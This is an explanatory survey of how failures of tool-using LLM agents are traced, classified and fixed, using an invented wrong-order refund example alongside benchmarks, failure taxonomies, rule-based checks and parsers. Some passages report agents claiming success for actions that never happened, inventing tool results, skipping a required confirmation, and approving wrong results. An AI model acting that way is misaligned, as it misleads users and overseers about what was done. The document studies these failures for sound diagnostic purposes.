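# How Failures of LLM Agents Are Detected, Traced to a Cause and Repaired

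## How a tool-using agent runs and what its trace records

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task over many steps. The model only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or paying a refund. Companies use agents for programming, customer service, research and office work.

An agent can misunderstand a request, perform valid operations on the wrong object and still report success, whereas a conventional program that hits a fault often stops with an error message. Engineers rely mainly on the trace, the step-by-step record of a run, to catch such failures, find where they began and stop them from recurring. Many papers call the trace a trajectory.

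### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the computer it runs on and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For a tool call, the program runs the function, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

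Suppose a user wants to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first requests a shell command that prints the file. Codex runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt, with an identifier that links the result to the call. After more rounds of calls and results, the model ends the turn with a short message saying that the diagram has been added.

Codex sends the whole conversation again with every model call, so whatever the model wrote at step 3 is part of its input at step 4 and every later step. Small errors can grow as the model builds on them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step and builds on the unnoticed mistake until it enters an infinite loop.

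The prompt also gets longer with each round, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. The history in the model's prompt at step 60 may therefore differ from what happened in steps 1 to 59.

### The harness and the planner

Engineers call everything around the model the harness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, list the parts that a developer can edit: prompt templates, tool specifications, the code that controls the order of events, configuration files, adapters, logging hooks and verification scripts. They use a scheme that sorts the harness's jobs into seven layers:

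- the environment in which actions run
- the tool interface
- context and memory, which determine what the model sees at each step
- the control of the loop, including retries and stopping
- logging
- verification of results
- permissions and security

Much of the work of building agents goes into these layers. Chen and colleagues examined roughly 57,780 development records (bug reports, code changes, release notes) from 30 open-source agent projects and classified about 45% of them as harness-related. An agent's success or failure thus depends on both the model and the harness, and the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about testing, and uses a separate term, "evaluation harness", for the software that runs and grades the tests.

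In some harnesses, a planner turns the user's request into steps and other parts carry them out. The planner may be a single model call or a separate agent. The division can also be looser, as in Codex, which gives its model an `update_plan` tool for writing and revising a task list during the ordinary loop. Other systems have a team of agents with fixed roles, or assemble a new team for each task. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark study of failure diagnosis, treats planning, orchestration and tool use as separate components even when one agent does all three, because each involves its own decisions. The separation matters when something goes wrong, because the executing part receives the plan as an instruction and can follow a mistaken plan perfectly.

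### Tool schemas

The model's only information about its tools comes from the definitions in its prompt. Each definition contains a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the fields a call may contain, their types and which ones are required. Codex's shell tool, for example, accepts a command, a working directory and a time limit, but requires only the command.

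Here is an invented schema, for illustration, from an online shop whose agent can issue refunds:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund one delivered order to the original payment method.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars, up to the order total"},
      "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "late", "customer_request"]}
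    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"]
  }
}
```

And a well-formed call to that tool:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1041", "amount": 38.00, "reason": "customer_request"}
}
```

All three required fields are present, each has the right type, and the reason is one of the permitted values. The schema can't be used to check whether A-1041 is the order the customer wants refunded.

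A tool can enforce rules that its schema doesn't. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, tools return an error if the agent uses a payment method missing from the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in a written policy. For example, an airline agent has to work out how many bags the passenger must pay for, and the booking tool accepts whatever number the agent enters.

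### A refund for the wrong order

The next example is a complete run from the invented shop. Customer C-207 writes, "I placed two orders this month. Please refund the second one." The customer ordered a desk lamp for $38 on March 2 and a kettle for $54 on March 9, and the shop has delivered both. In the trace below, each tool step includes the model call that requested it.

| Step | Type | What happens |
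|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Writes a plan: list the orders, identify the one to refund, check the policy, issue the refund, reply. |
| 2 | Tool call | `list_orders` returns A-1077 (kettle, March 9, $54.00), then A-1041 (desk lamp, March 2, $38.00). |
| 3 | Model call | Concludes that "the second one" is A-1041. |
| 4 | Tool call | `get_order` for A-1041 returns: delivered, paid by card, no earlier refund. |
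| 5 | Tool call | `check_policy` for A-1041 returns: eligible for a full refund. |
| 6 | Tool call | `refund_order` for A-1041, $38.00, returns: completed. In the database, A-1041 changes from "delivered" to "refunded". |
| 7 | Tool call | `get_order` for A-1041 returns: refunded. |
| 8 | Final answer | "I have refunded your second order. The money should reach your card within five days." |

The mistake is at step 3, where the agent treats the second order listed as the second order placed, although the shop's software lists the newest order first. The later steps are formally correct. The agent checks the policy before it pays, the amount matches the order it chose, and step 7 confirms that the refund went through. But the customer gets $38 instead of $54. The agent's final answer could have been word for word the same if it had refunded the kettle.

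One could also say that the agent should have asked. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) study such requests, for example "return the shirt I bought last week" from a user who bought several. All 516 of their tasks require the agent to consult the user to clear up an ambiguity, report that something is impossible or get approval. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of the tasks when it had to ask for the missing details, and on 78.1% when its prompt included them.

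### What a trace has to record

If the shop logs only final answers, the refund looks like a success. If it logs everything the model wrote, an engineer can find the odd conclusion at step 3 but can't explain it. The tool may have returned the order list without dates, in which case the tool needs to change. The model may have received the dates and not used them, which may call for a clearer prompt or a better model. Or the harness may have trimmed the dates to save space before passing the list to the model, in which case the harness needs to change. To tell these cases apart, the trace must include the tool's raw result at step 2 and the exact input to the model at step 3.

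The trace format in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* records which component acted at each step, the complete input it received, its output and, for any tool call, the arguments, result and status. For the whole run, it records the task instruction, the prompts, the set of tools and the system's code.

A trace also needs to record state changes, because a tool's status can be misleading. In one run from the other study by Chen and colleagues, an agent tries to request money through a simulated payment app but omits the other person's email address, which is required. The harness suppresses the resulting error, records the step as a success, and then lets the agent declare the task finished, although no payment request exists. The problem is visible only in a record of the app's state changes, which shows that nothing changed.

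Failures are harder to diagnose from incomplete traces. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failed runs from Who&When, an earlier collection that preserved agents' outputs but not their inputs, and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably say what had gone wrong. They then collected 220 failed runs with full traces and tested an LLM-based diagnosis tool on them. The tool named the decisive step in 30% of cases with the full trace, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs and the run-level information. It identified the responsible component more often, and its accuracy on that task fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%.

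Not every logging system collects full traces by default. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the widely used open monitoring standard OpenTelemetry, makes the model's inputs, outputs, system instructions and tool definitions optional, so a developer must turn on their collection. There are good reasons for this default, since messages are likely to contain personal data and tool definitions can be large. After a failure, though, a team that kept the defaults may know which model ran and how much text it processed but not what the text was.

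Even then, some material is inaccessible. The reasoning that Codex's model produces between actions comes back as a readable summary with an encrypted body. Length is another obstacle. Huo and colleagues note that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

### How benchmarks decide success

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each one. The evaluation software puts a simulated environment into a known starting state, lets the agent work and then applies the rule. Some rules compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. Others inspect the environment, because an agent's report of its own actions is unreliable. In Anthropic's example, a travel-booking agent may write that it has reserved a flight, but the rule checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

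A benchmark would catch the wrong refund because its answer key would require a refund on A-1077 and no change to A-1041, and the final database meets neither requirement. But the grade would not show that the error occurred at step 3. It also depends on someone having written down the right outcome in advance, and a real shop has no such answer key for its daily requests.

AppWorld is one of several benchmarks that recur in research on agent failures. It simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. *ProST* (2025) reports that it has 750 tasks, 457 functions for agents to call and data on around 100 fictitious people. AppWorld's tests compare the databases before and after a run, and an agent passes only if it made all the expected changes and no others.

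In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working imitations of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and wrote 812 tasks for agents to perform there through a web browser. Grading programs either check the resulting pages and databases or compare the agent's answer with a reference, using a language model to assess whether differently worded answers are equivalent.

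In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who talks to the agent, and the agent must use a retailer's or an airline's tools while following a written policy. Yao and colleagues count a run as a success if the final database matches the single correct one and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed.

Its successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom help desk where the simulated customer also has tools, so the agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) grades these tasks by testing conditions on the final state, such as whether the phone has service.

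The main score is usually the share of tasks passed, but some benchmarks also report a stricter one. AppWorld derives its tasks from templates, typically several to a template, and also reports how often an agent passes every task from a template. On one set of original AppWorld tasks, the GPT-5.5 agent tested by Chen and colleagues passed 85.3% of the tasks, but it passed every task for only 70.6% of the templates. Answer keys can also be wrong. For example, *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a release of τ²-bench with more than 75 corrections to its airline and retail tasks.

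## What counts as a failure

The refund agent made one wrong inference, triggered no error and finished with a confident message. Most engineers would say the run failed. They also say "failure" when a tool call breaks and works on the second try, or when an automated check raises a warning about a run that went fine. A count of failures can be many times higher or lower depending on which meaning the researcher uses.

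### Failures, flags and recovered errors

A task failure is a run that does not achieve what the task required, such as one that refunds the wrong order. A flag is a check's report that something in a run broke a requirement, whether or not the task failed. Suppose the shop checks that every refund message states the amount. The agent's last message doesn't state it, so it would get a flag even if the agent had refunded the right order.

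A silent failure is a task failure that raises no error and leaves output that looks normal, as the refund did. A recovered error is a mistake that the agent or the harness corrects before it spoils the result. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with both a recovered error and a fatal one. Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, had to search a PDF, but its web-browsing agent could not download the file. The coordinating agent passed the job to a file-handling agent, which downloaded the PDF. That agent then tried to open it at a path that did not exist, and the run never recovered.

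Checks flag problems much more often than agents fail their tasks. AgentFixer is a set of checks and diagnostic tools from IBM. Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) applied it to CUGA, IBM's multi-agent system for businesses, on 24 AppWorld tasks. They report detection rates of 64–88% across model calls, yet CUGA solved 14 of the 24 tasks when it ran on GPT-4o. They explain that many of the flags were minor and that models often correct small deviations themselves.

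An agent can make a serious-sounding error and still succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives figures for "incorrect verification", in which an agent checks a wrong result and approves it. With Gemini-3-Flash, this error appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. A developer who finds this error in a Gemini run therefore has good reason to look closer, but in a GPT-OSS run it is weaker evidence of failure.

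### Hard cases

Suppose the refund agent leaves out a closing brace in its tool call. The call is invalid JSON (the text format for such calls), so the harness rejects it and returns an error. The model sends a corrected version, and the customer gets the right refund. The run contains a recovered error and perhaps a flag, but no task failure. AgentFixer rates severity by type and treats every schema violation as critical, so it rates a call with a missing field as critical even if the next attempt succeeds.

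A retry can also do harm. If the shop's software had paid the refund and then returned a garbled confirmation, a second call might pay the customer twice. Whether an error counts as recovered therefore depends on the state of the shop's database as well as the next message in the trace.

Now suppose the shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before any refund. The agent correctly picks the kettle but refunds it without asking. The final database is right, so a benchmark that compares databases would pass the run. But the policy is part of the task, so this is a silent task failure. Barke and colleagues also treat a policy violation as a failure in its own right. Nobody lost anything in this run, but the rule is there to prevent refunds on the wrong order, and an agent that skips it will eventually make one. Only a check on the trace would catch the omission, and Huo and colleagues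 observe that developers who inspect traces by hand rarely turn what they look for into automated tests.

Refusals are harder to classify. In 9 of the 44 failed Magentic-One runs that Barke and colleagues examined, the decisive event was a block, a category that covers safety refusals, CAPTCHAs, login pages, paywalls and notices that forbid automated access. An agent that stops at such a notice has arguably behaved well, but a benchmark that expects an answer gives it no credit. The user didn't get the answer, so the run can be a task failure without any error by the agent. In other cases the answer key is wrong, as it was for the τ²-bench tasks that needed correction, and a correct refusal is wrongly scored as a failure. Engineers who count these runs with the rest may change the agent so that it pushes past barriers it should respect.

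Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether a behavior is correct. Huo and colleagues point out that the problem is worse for agents because several answers may be acceptable, and a good answer for a product manager may be a poor one for a technical lead.

### Wrong plans, schema violations and brittle prompts

Mulian and colleagues list planner misalignment, schema violations and brittle prompt dependencies among CUGA's recurrent problems. Each calls for a different kind of evidence.

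Planner misalignment is a wrong plan made from a clear request. In one AppWorld task, the user has posted a question on Amazon about a T-shirt order and wants to know whether anyone has had trouble with fading. CUGA's planner, running on Mistral Medium, planned to check the product reviews instead of the replies to the user's question. CUGA solved the task when it used GPT-4o. An engineer needs only the request and the plan to show this kind of failure.

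An agent can also depart from a sound plan. The refund agent's plan included identifying the right order and checking the policy, so if the agent had skipped the policy check, the failure would not have been due to the plan. Barke and colleagues use yes/no questions to distinguish departures from misaligned plans. A failure is a departure if the agent pursued the user's actual goal and had all the information it needed, but skipped, reordered or added an action against the plan or policy. The plan is misaligned if the agent misunderstood the user and so pursued the wrong goal. If the request lacked a necessary detail, they use a third label, under-specified intent.

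The distinction determines whether the planner or the part that carries out the plan needs repair. Huo and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' analysis of 10,000 traces from programming agents, which found that a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

A schema violation is an input or output with a missing field, a misnamed field or a value of the wrong type. AgentFixer found inputs in CUGA with a field called `applications` where the schema had `available_apps`. An engineer can prove the violation by comparing the data with the schema, but to show that it mattered, they also have to find a component that looked for `available_apps` and went wrong without it. Because the misnamed field was in an input, they would first suspect whatever assembled that input, then the model that received it.

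An agent has a brittle prompt dependency when its behavior depends on incidental wording, variable names or examples in a prompt. CUGA's prompts used different names for the same variable, which Mulian and colleagues link to mismatched arguments and parsing errors. Some of the worked examples also contradicted the guidelines.

A single trace can't prove brittleness, because it contains only one version of the prompt. The engineer has to change only the incidental feature, for example by renaming a variable throughout, and then run the same tasks several times with each version. A difference in success rates larger than the usual variation between repeated runs is evidence of brittleness. The contradictory examples are a borderline case. A model that follows the example and ignores the guideline has received conflicting instructions, and the conflict is visible in the prompt before anyone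 runs it.

### Three taxonomies

Three taxonomies of agent failures recur in the literature: MAST, TRAIL and the nine categories of AgentRx. They differ in what they label, so their percentages are not interchangeable.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of agents. Six experts read 150 traces using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers first describe what they see and then derive categories from the descriptions. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups. Across 1,642 traces, 44.2% of the failures concerned system design, such as an agent disobeying the task specification, 32.3% arose between agents, such as one withholding information from another, and 23.5% concerned verification and stopping. A single run can have several of these labels, but MAST has no label for a malformed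 tool call.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels individual errors. Its categories draw on earlier research and cover reasoning, planning and execution errors, including low-level faults such as rate limits and failed logins. Four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors in 148 traces of web-research and bug-fixing tasks, recording the location, evidence and estimated impact of each.

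Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%, but about 44% of the errors in the group containing those two types had low impact. For example, one agent printed the first 20 characters of a file listing instead of the first 20 entries. Execution errors were rare, though the researchers warn that they can be catastrophic. The frequencies partly reflect the setup, because the researchers added constraints to the coding agent's prompt, such as limits on output length, to induce more errors.

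AgentRx, from Microsoft researchers, gives each failed run one label. Three annotators first marked every point at which an agent failed to make progress toward a correct outcome, including errors it later recovered from. For the final count, they labeled only the critical step, defined as the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. They revised the categories until new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure.

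The runs came from τ-bench's retail tasks, Magentic-One, Flash (an agent that diagnoses incidents in production cloud services) and RelWork, a mixture of runs from MAST's collection and Who&When. The annotators labeled RelWork only after finalizing the definitions, to test whether the categories would also fit those runs.

| Cause at the critical step | τ-bench (39 runs) | Flash (42) | Magentic-One (44) | RelWork (45) |
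|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from instructions or plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Invents, alters or omits information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Makes an invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Misinterprets a tool's output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Makes a wrong plan from the user's request | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Lacks a necessary detail from the user | 33.3% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
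| Has no tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Meets a safety or access block | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| Meets a connection or system fault | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |

These figures depend heavily on the setting. Missing details account for a third of the failures in τ-bench, where the agent can ask a simulated customer, and for none of the Magentic-One failures. Flash has no failures from wrong plans, perhaps because it follows a written troubleshooting guide and has less planning to do.

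The refund run's label would depend on the scheme. In TRAIL and AgentRx, it would be a misinterpretation of a tool's output, if the order list included the dates. In MAST, the nearest mode is failure to ask for clarification. The first label suggests making the order list clearer, and the second suggests adding a rule about when to consult the customer.

Two of the teams measured how consistently annotators chose the same labels, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two annotators agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Annotators who agree on 90% of cases, with 20% expected by chance, have a kappa of 0.875. For MAST, three annotators reached 0.88 on 15 traces. For AgentRx, the three pairs of annotators scored 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90 on 30 runs, and the paper gives the mean as 0.89. These values are high,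 but the samples are small. AgentRx's 30 runs also came from the three datasets used to develop its categories, so the score is weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar systems.

Deshpande and colleagues instead report that reviewers changed the labels on 5–6% of the steps they checked. This is a weaker test because the reviewers were revising existing labels, and most steps contain no error, so their labels are easy to leave unchanged.

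### Conflicting figures on parsing errors

Mulian and colleagues write that parsing-related incidents account for nearly 38% of observed task failures in production deployments of CUGA, more than any other source. They don't give the number of failures, the models involved or how they assigned causes. In AgentRx's benchmark, an invalid tool call was the critical failure in one of 170 runs. A 38% share would be about 65 runs, so chance can't explain the gap.

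The two papers define their categories differently. AgentRx's covers only tool calls that the tool explicitly reports as malformed. IBM's covers any model response that the next component can't use, and its examples are malformed JSON, missing fields and "instruction noncompliance". A garbled plan passed from one agent to another fits IBM's definition but not AgentRx's. An ignored instruction would normally go under AgentRx's first category, which accounts for 18–33% of critical failures. The published figures don't show how much of the 38% this difference in definitions explains.

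The denominator may differ too. If ten failed runs each contain three malformed calls that the agent corrected and one misread result that ruined the task, malformed calls are 75% of the errors and 0% of the critical failures. TRAIL's 42% for formatting and instruction problems is a share of errors. IBM's phrase "task failures" suggests a count of failed tasks, so the idea that IBM counted incidents is conjecture.

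A third possibility, also conjecture, is that IBM's engineers counted visible errors, while AgentRx's figure reflects the first decisive error in each run. A parser raises an exception on broken JSON, but an agent can misread a list of orders without raising one, so a team that works from error logs will find more parsing errors than misreadings. Barke and colleagues report that their own diagnostic tool made a related mistake on a Magentic-One run. The coordinating agent wrongly believed that a PDF had downloaded and planned on that basis, but the tool attributed the failure to a conspicuous safety block late in the run.

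There is better evidence that models and harnesses matter. Mulian and colleagues found that parsing failures were especially common with smaller models such as Llama 4 and Mistral Medium, whereas AgentRx's τ-bench runs used GPT-4o. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* reports a similar contrast for errors in general, with 2.6 failure modes per failed run for Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

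*MASLab* (2025) examines AgentVerse, a multi-agent framework in which the model must first list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With the small model Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors caused 22% to 57% of failures, depending on the test set. These runs ended without an answer, so a figure like 38% can be a genuine share of failed tasks. However, *MASLab* uses this example because it was an outlier.

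Whether a malformed response ends the run depends on the harness. IBM later gave CUGA a parser that tries strict validation first and then looser methods, including repairing broken JSON, and reports steadier results. Barke and colleagues also ran their automated diagnosis on 1,022 MAST traces and found that invalid calls were prominent in some frameworks. Overall, invalid calls were the critical failure in at most 7.6% of runs, which is the combined share of the four AgentRx labels that MAST lacks, including the one for invalid calls. There are no human labels to check these results against.

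Small models or a strict parser may have produced IBM's 38%, but this is still conjecture because the paper doesn't describe the deployments behind the figure. IBM could settle much of this by labeling the critical step in a sample of CUGA's failed production runs and counting the parsing errors separately. Without such a sample, readers can't treat the 38% as the share of failures that a better parser would prevent.

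## Rule-based checks

A rule-based check is a program that tests whether part of a run meets an explicit condition and flags it if not. It contains no language model, so it is fast and always gives the same result on the same data. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a monitor that takes about 7 microseconds per trace. Malformed output is the easiest failure to detect this way. Other failures require more evidence, sometimes including a full record of the run and its effects.

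### From one message to the whole run

Syntax and schema validation needs only one message and the tool's definition. The validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) tests whether the named function exists, whether the call includes every required argument and no undeclared ones, and whether each value has the right type. It would reject a call to a nonexistent `refund_purchase` tool, or an amount written as "thirty-eight".

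Code parsing does the same job for agents that write programs. A parser converts the code into a syntax tree, an outline of its statements, and reports an error if it can't. In *ADK Arena*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding model build agents with 51 software frameworks. They ran a compile check and an import check on each program and searched it for more than 40 patterns of common mistakes. When a program failed, their software compared the error with over 70 known ones and sent the model a suggested fix. Code that parses can still crash, so they also ran each program on a real task.

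Pattern and fuzzy matching compare an output with the information it should reflect. A regular expression, a formal description of a text pattern, can extract every order number from a message, and fuzzy matching allows for small differences in spelling. Mulian and colleagues use both to find details that a model cut, changed or invented. *RGFC* (2026) tests whether the wording of the user's request supports the values in a tool call. The refund customer never typed an order number, so a check on that run would also have to search the tool results. Both order numbers appear there.

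A precondition must hold before a tool runs, and a postcondition must hold afterwards. *Soteria* (2026) writes them as a contract (*P*, *Q*) for each tool, where *P* is a condition on the tool's inputs and *Q* is a condition on its inputs and outputs. Some preconditions also depend on the state of the environment. *StateMirror* (2026) checks a coding agent's proposed call against the current workspace, because the file the call would edit may not exist.

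A precondition check can stop a harmful call, but a postcondition is checked only after the tool has run. The algorithm in *ToolGate* (2026) runs a tool, tests its postcondition and tries another tool if the test fails. That is reasonable for a search, but a refund tool would already have paid the customer by the time the test failed.

State comparison lists what changed in the environment between the start and end of a run, as AppWorld's tests do. It would expose a payment request that an agent reported but never created. Without a known correct result to compare against, a shop has to rely on general conditions, such as "only the order named in the call changed".

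Checking a rule about the order of steps requires the whole trace. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives the example of two runs in which an agent answers a question about some code in identical words, after searching and reading the files in one run and retrieving nothing in the other. AgentLTL expresses its rules in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". A condition that must hold throughout a run, such as "the refunds on an order never exceed its price", is called an invariant.

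Harnesses can also enforce such rules during a run, when less evidence is available. The rules in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can refer to earlier calls and to the current state of the tools, but not to the result of the call the model is still writing.

### Three checks on the refund

The following checks use the schema, the database and the order of steps from the refund example.

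```
check_schema(call):
    require call.name == "refund_order"
    require order_id, amount and reason are present
    require order_id is a string and amount is a number
    require reason in {"damaged", "late", "customer_request"}

check_state(call, customer, before, after):
    order = before.orders[call.order_id]
    require order.customer == customer              # preconditions
    require order.status == "delivered"
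    require 0 < call.amount <= order.total
    require after.orders[call.order_id].status == "refunded"
    require all other orders are unchanged          # postconditions

check_sequence(trace):
    for each refund_order step r:
        require an earlier check_policy step p
            with p.order_id == r.order_id
            and p.result == "eligible"
```

| Check | Evidence from the run | Result |
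|---|---|---|
| Schema | Step 6 contains "A-1041", 38.00 and "customer_request". | Pass |
| State | A-1041 belongs to C-207, was delivered and cost $38. It is now refunded, and A-1077 is unchanged. | Pass |
| Sequence | Step 5 found A-1041 eligible before step 6 refunded it. | Pass |

All three checks pass even though the agent refunded the lamp instead of the kettle, because none of them compares the order number with the customer's words. The shop could flag this run by adding a rule for the phrase "the second one" that sorts the orders by date and requires a refund on the second. But the next customer may write "the kettle" or "the one that came last week", and nobody can list all such phrases in advance, which is why the shop uses a language model.

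Gurram measured the harm from a single argument that is valid but wrong by changing one value in an agent's first tool call before it ran, for example from London to Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the outcome was wrong in 52.4% of unaltered runs and 74.5% of altered runs. In 286 pairs, only the altered run failed, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the right value. The models were older, such as GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, so newer models may recover more often.

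### Constrained decoding

A harness can prevent the model from writing an invalid call instead of checking the call afterward. For each token it writes, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding removes every token that would break the schema before that choice. After `"reason": "` in a refund call, the only tokens left would be those that can begin "damaged", "late" or "customer_request".

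Without constrained decoding, recent models still break schemas at very different rates. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 on a question-answering pipeline. The prompt contained the schema, and a program validated each of 3,997 responses. The failure rate was 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most failures were responses wrapped in a Markdown code fence, which a strict parser rejects. The harness returned each error to the model and allowed up to three retries, and 948 of 973 runs eventually finished.

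In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five small models on 14 tasks with and without constraints. Each model produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks without constraints and on all 14 with them.

*ExtractBench* (2026) reports that the constrained output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the JSON Schema standard and so reject some schemas. On a 369-field schema for financial filings, the models it tested produced no valid output with or without these modes.

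A decoder also can't enforce a condition that isn't in the schema. The rule that a refund must not exceed the order's price depends on the shop's database, so the shop still needs a separate check.

Models follow a required format more reliably than they fill it with correct values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts into a given schema. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference exactly, and 46.9% of its responses were entirely correct.

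The evidence conflicts on whether constraints themselves improve the content. In Chavan's tests they mostly did, because many errors were in format, such as a price written as text. Accuracy for the smaller Llama model rose from 77% to 99% with one decoding library. However, that model filled the body of a required email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which passed the scoring.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found the opposite when Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, turned 200 meeting requests into calendar calls. All its calls were valid with or without format constraints, but the constraints reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48%. Almost all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Ray suggests that a rigid format leaves a small model less room to work out its answer. This result comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence about large ones,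 but it shows that a rising validity rate can't replace a test of correctness.

Constraints can also affect whether the model calls a tool. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a grammar that removes the tokens a model needs to begin a tool call. The model then produces a valid answer without using the tool, and no error appears. A grammar that lists the tools but has no option to decline forces the model to call one, even when none is relevant. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool called for a legal question.

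### Cascaded parsing

Many harnesses try to repair malformed output. A cascaded parser tries a strict method first and looser ones only if that fails. Suppose the refund agent wraps a correct call in a code fence and adds a stray comma at the end. The strict parser rejects the text, a second stage removes the fence, and a third deletes the comma. The harness can then validate the result against the schema and run the call.

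Mulian and colleagues later added a cascading parser like this to all of CUGA's agents because malformed JSON persisted even when the prompt included the schema. The parser repairs JSON and can also fall back on feedback from running the code. They don't measure its effect separately from that of their other changes.

A lenient parser can turn a visible error into a silent one. Suppose the agent picks the kettle, but the model reaches its output limit partway through the amount:

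```
{"order_id": "A-1077", "reason": "customer_request", "amount": 5
```

A strict parser would raise an error, and the agent could try again. A repair routine might add the missing brace, producing a valid request to refund $5 instead of $54. That request would also pass the price check, because the amount is below the order total.

Published systems contain similar risks. *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC* (2026) describes a function-calling system that deletes undeclared arguments and turns a call to an unavailable function into a decision to make no call. Pydantic, the popular Python library used in Verma's tests, by default converts some values to the expected type and ignores extra fields. If a model misspells the name of an optional field, Pydantic drops the value without raising an error.

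Gurram traced a large error to one parsing rule. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of its checkable baseline runs, and many of its answers contained invented results. Simple text matching marked 63.4% of those runs correct. A deterministic validator accepted 5.6% after comparing the calls, the final state and the answer with the correct ones.

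Strict parsing can also lower an agent's success rate. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) changed the form of agents' tools and compared a harness that rejected calls that didn't fit with one that translated them into calls to the original tools. With one heavily merged set of tools, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate was 69 percentage points higher with translation than with rejection. In some other settings, rejection followed by a retry worked better, by up to 13 points. Translation is safer than repair by guesswork when each nonstandard call corresponds to exactly one valid call.

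Removing a code fence is also fairly safe, but the parser should record each removal. When Verma removed the fences from 681 failed responses, only 48% passed validation. Most of the others had text that was too long, which the original parsing error did not show. A developer who counted every removed fence as a success would have missed this problem. For irreversible actions such as refunds, it makes sense to accept only strictly valid calls and send everything else back to the model.

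### AgentScope

Deterministic rules can't easily express conditions such as "the action fits its purpose". AgentScope, a diagnostic system from September 2026, still writes such conditions as rules but uses a language model to check whether they hold. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls these conditions "neural invariants".

AgentScope first converts a trace into a graph. Each node is a step, with a summary of its purpose, its reasoning and action, and signals such as the agent's confidence or a decision to stop. The edges show which steps depend on which. The system then tests ten invariants, one for each type of failure in its taxonomy, including repeated steps, premature stopping and invalid tool calls. The one for mismatched actions is violated if

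∃ action step *t* : ¬aligned(purpose of step *t* − 1, action and arguments at step *t*)

In words, some action doesn't fit the purpose stated just before it. The function `aligned` prompts a model for a yes/no answer. Finally, a model reads the collected violations and selects the one that best explains the bad outcome.

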